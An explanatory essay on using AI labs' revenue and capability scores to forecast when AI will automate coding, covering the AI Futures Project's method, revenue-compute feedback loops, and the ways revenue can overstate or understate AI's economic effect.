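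In August 2026, the AI Futures Project brought revenue back as one of three ways to estimate when AI will automate coding. The milestone it uses is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method has several steps:

1. Measure the models' abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The best models stood at 161 in August and were gaining about 15 points a year.
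2. Relate the score to the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points.
3. Guess how much that company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder.
4. Work back from the revenue to a score, and use the rest of the model to estimate when AI will reach it, allowing for changes in computing power and for help from AI in research.

The third step is the most speculative. One sign suggested in the discussion of *Q1 2026 timelines update* was AI coding revenue on course to exceed the combined income of all software engineers. But revenue might never reach that level if AI takes over the work at a much lower price.

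While revenue grows quickly, a wrong guess about the right revenue figure has little effect on when a company would reach it. The AI Futures Project expected growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. At sixfold growth, Anthropic would go from $65 billion at the end of July 2026 to $1 trillion in about a year and a half. If the right figure is $5 trillion instead, reaching it would take 11 months longer.

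The growth rate matters more. Between July and October, Anthropic's run rate grew at an annualized pace of only about 2.4 times. At that pace, it would reach $1 trillion in about three years instead of one and a half. Three months is too short to be sure, but growth now seems to be slowing even more than the forecasters had allowed for.

Lifland and colleagues also acknowledge that revenue depends on profit margins and on how much computing a lab uses to serve customers rather than do research, and that the link between the score and revenue may change as models improve. They gave the most weight to a different method, which estimates how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI makes programmers twice as fast today, that it will make them twenty times as fast at the Automated Coder milestone, and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months.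 That puts the milestone about 21 months away, in the spring of 2028.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for each method and fed them into the same model. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but may still have leaned toward their existing views. So the agreement is weaker evidence than if three separate groups had reached it.

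Even if the forecast date for the Automated Coder is correct, takeoff could be fast or slow. In this model, the next stages depend mainly on how quickly AI learns to choose good research directions and how much computing power it has for experiments. A lab's sales are weak evidence of the first. In December 2025, Eli Lifland thought there was a 30% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at almost everything, in under a year, and a 60% chance in under three. Since August 2026, the group has assumed in its forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

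### The loop from revenue to better models

Revenue also contributes to AI progress. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which helps build better models. Epoch AI cites this loop as one reason to track the labs' revenue.

The strength of the loop depends on how much a model improves with more training compute. In the AI Futures Project's model, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points to the score. If it added 15 points, revenue would also rise tenfold, and the lab could afford the next increase while spending the same share of its revenue. If it added only 7.5 points, revenue would rise about 3.2-fold, and the lab would need investors, better research methods or cheaper chips to keep the same pace.

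Labs have relied on all of these. New investment lets a lab build before customers have paid, so the loop strengthens while investors are optimistic and weakens quickly when they aren't. Labs also wait more than a year for most of the computing they order, which adds a long delay to the loop.

A second loop does not depend on customers, because AI can help build its own successor. According to Rijo, Anthropic states in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. If Anthropic is right, this loop could keep capabilities growing quickly even while sales are flat. Anthropic has reasons to describe its technology as powerful as it prepares to sell shares, but it also had to expect questions about the extra safety rules that meeting this definition triggers.

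### How revenue can mislead

Revenue understates AI's effect if labs keep their best systems for themselves. Anthropic's staff began using the Mythos Preview model on February 24, 2026, six weeks before its public announcement. During that time, the model could speed up Anthropic's research without bringing in revenue. Revenue would understate AI's effect even more if labs delayed releases longer or moved chips from customers to research.

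Revenue also understates AI's effect on the economy if competition passes the gains to users. After OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, a customer who kept sending the same requests paid OpenAI a fifth as much for equally useful work.

Revenue can overstate AI's effect on the economy if customers spend before they see results. A company may pay for thousands of agents because its competitors do, and find a year later that its output hasn't risen. So far, programmers' output of finished software has risen much less than their use of AI, which suggests that some current spending is of this kind. A lab can also increase sales for a while by taking computing away from research, but this sets back its next model.

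A slowdown could therefore mean several things, and revenue alone can't show which of them is happening.

| Cause of slower revenue growth | What else we would expect to see | What it would say about AI's effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computing power | Prices hold or rise, and labs pay extra for capacity | The effect comes later |
| Price competition | Usage keeps growing quickly as prices fall | Users gain more than revenue shows |
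| Labs keep computing for research | Research takes a larger share of computing | A larger effect may follow if the research succeeds |
| Customers aren't getting results | Usage levels off even though prices fall | Earlier revenue overstated the effect |

There were signs of the first two explanations in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic was paying extra for computing while prices fell, and customers in Ramp's data kept using more tokens even as their spending stalled. But token use doesn't prove results, because an agent that fails and retries also uses tokens. The last explanation would be more convincing if token use also stopped growing while models improved and got cheaper.
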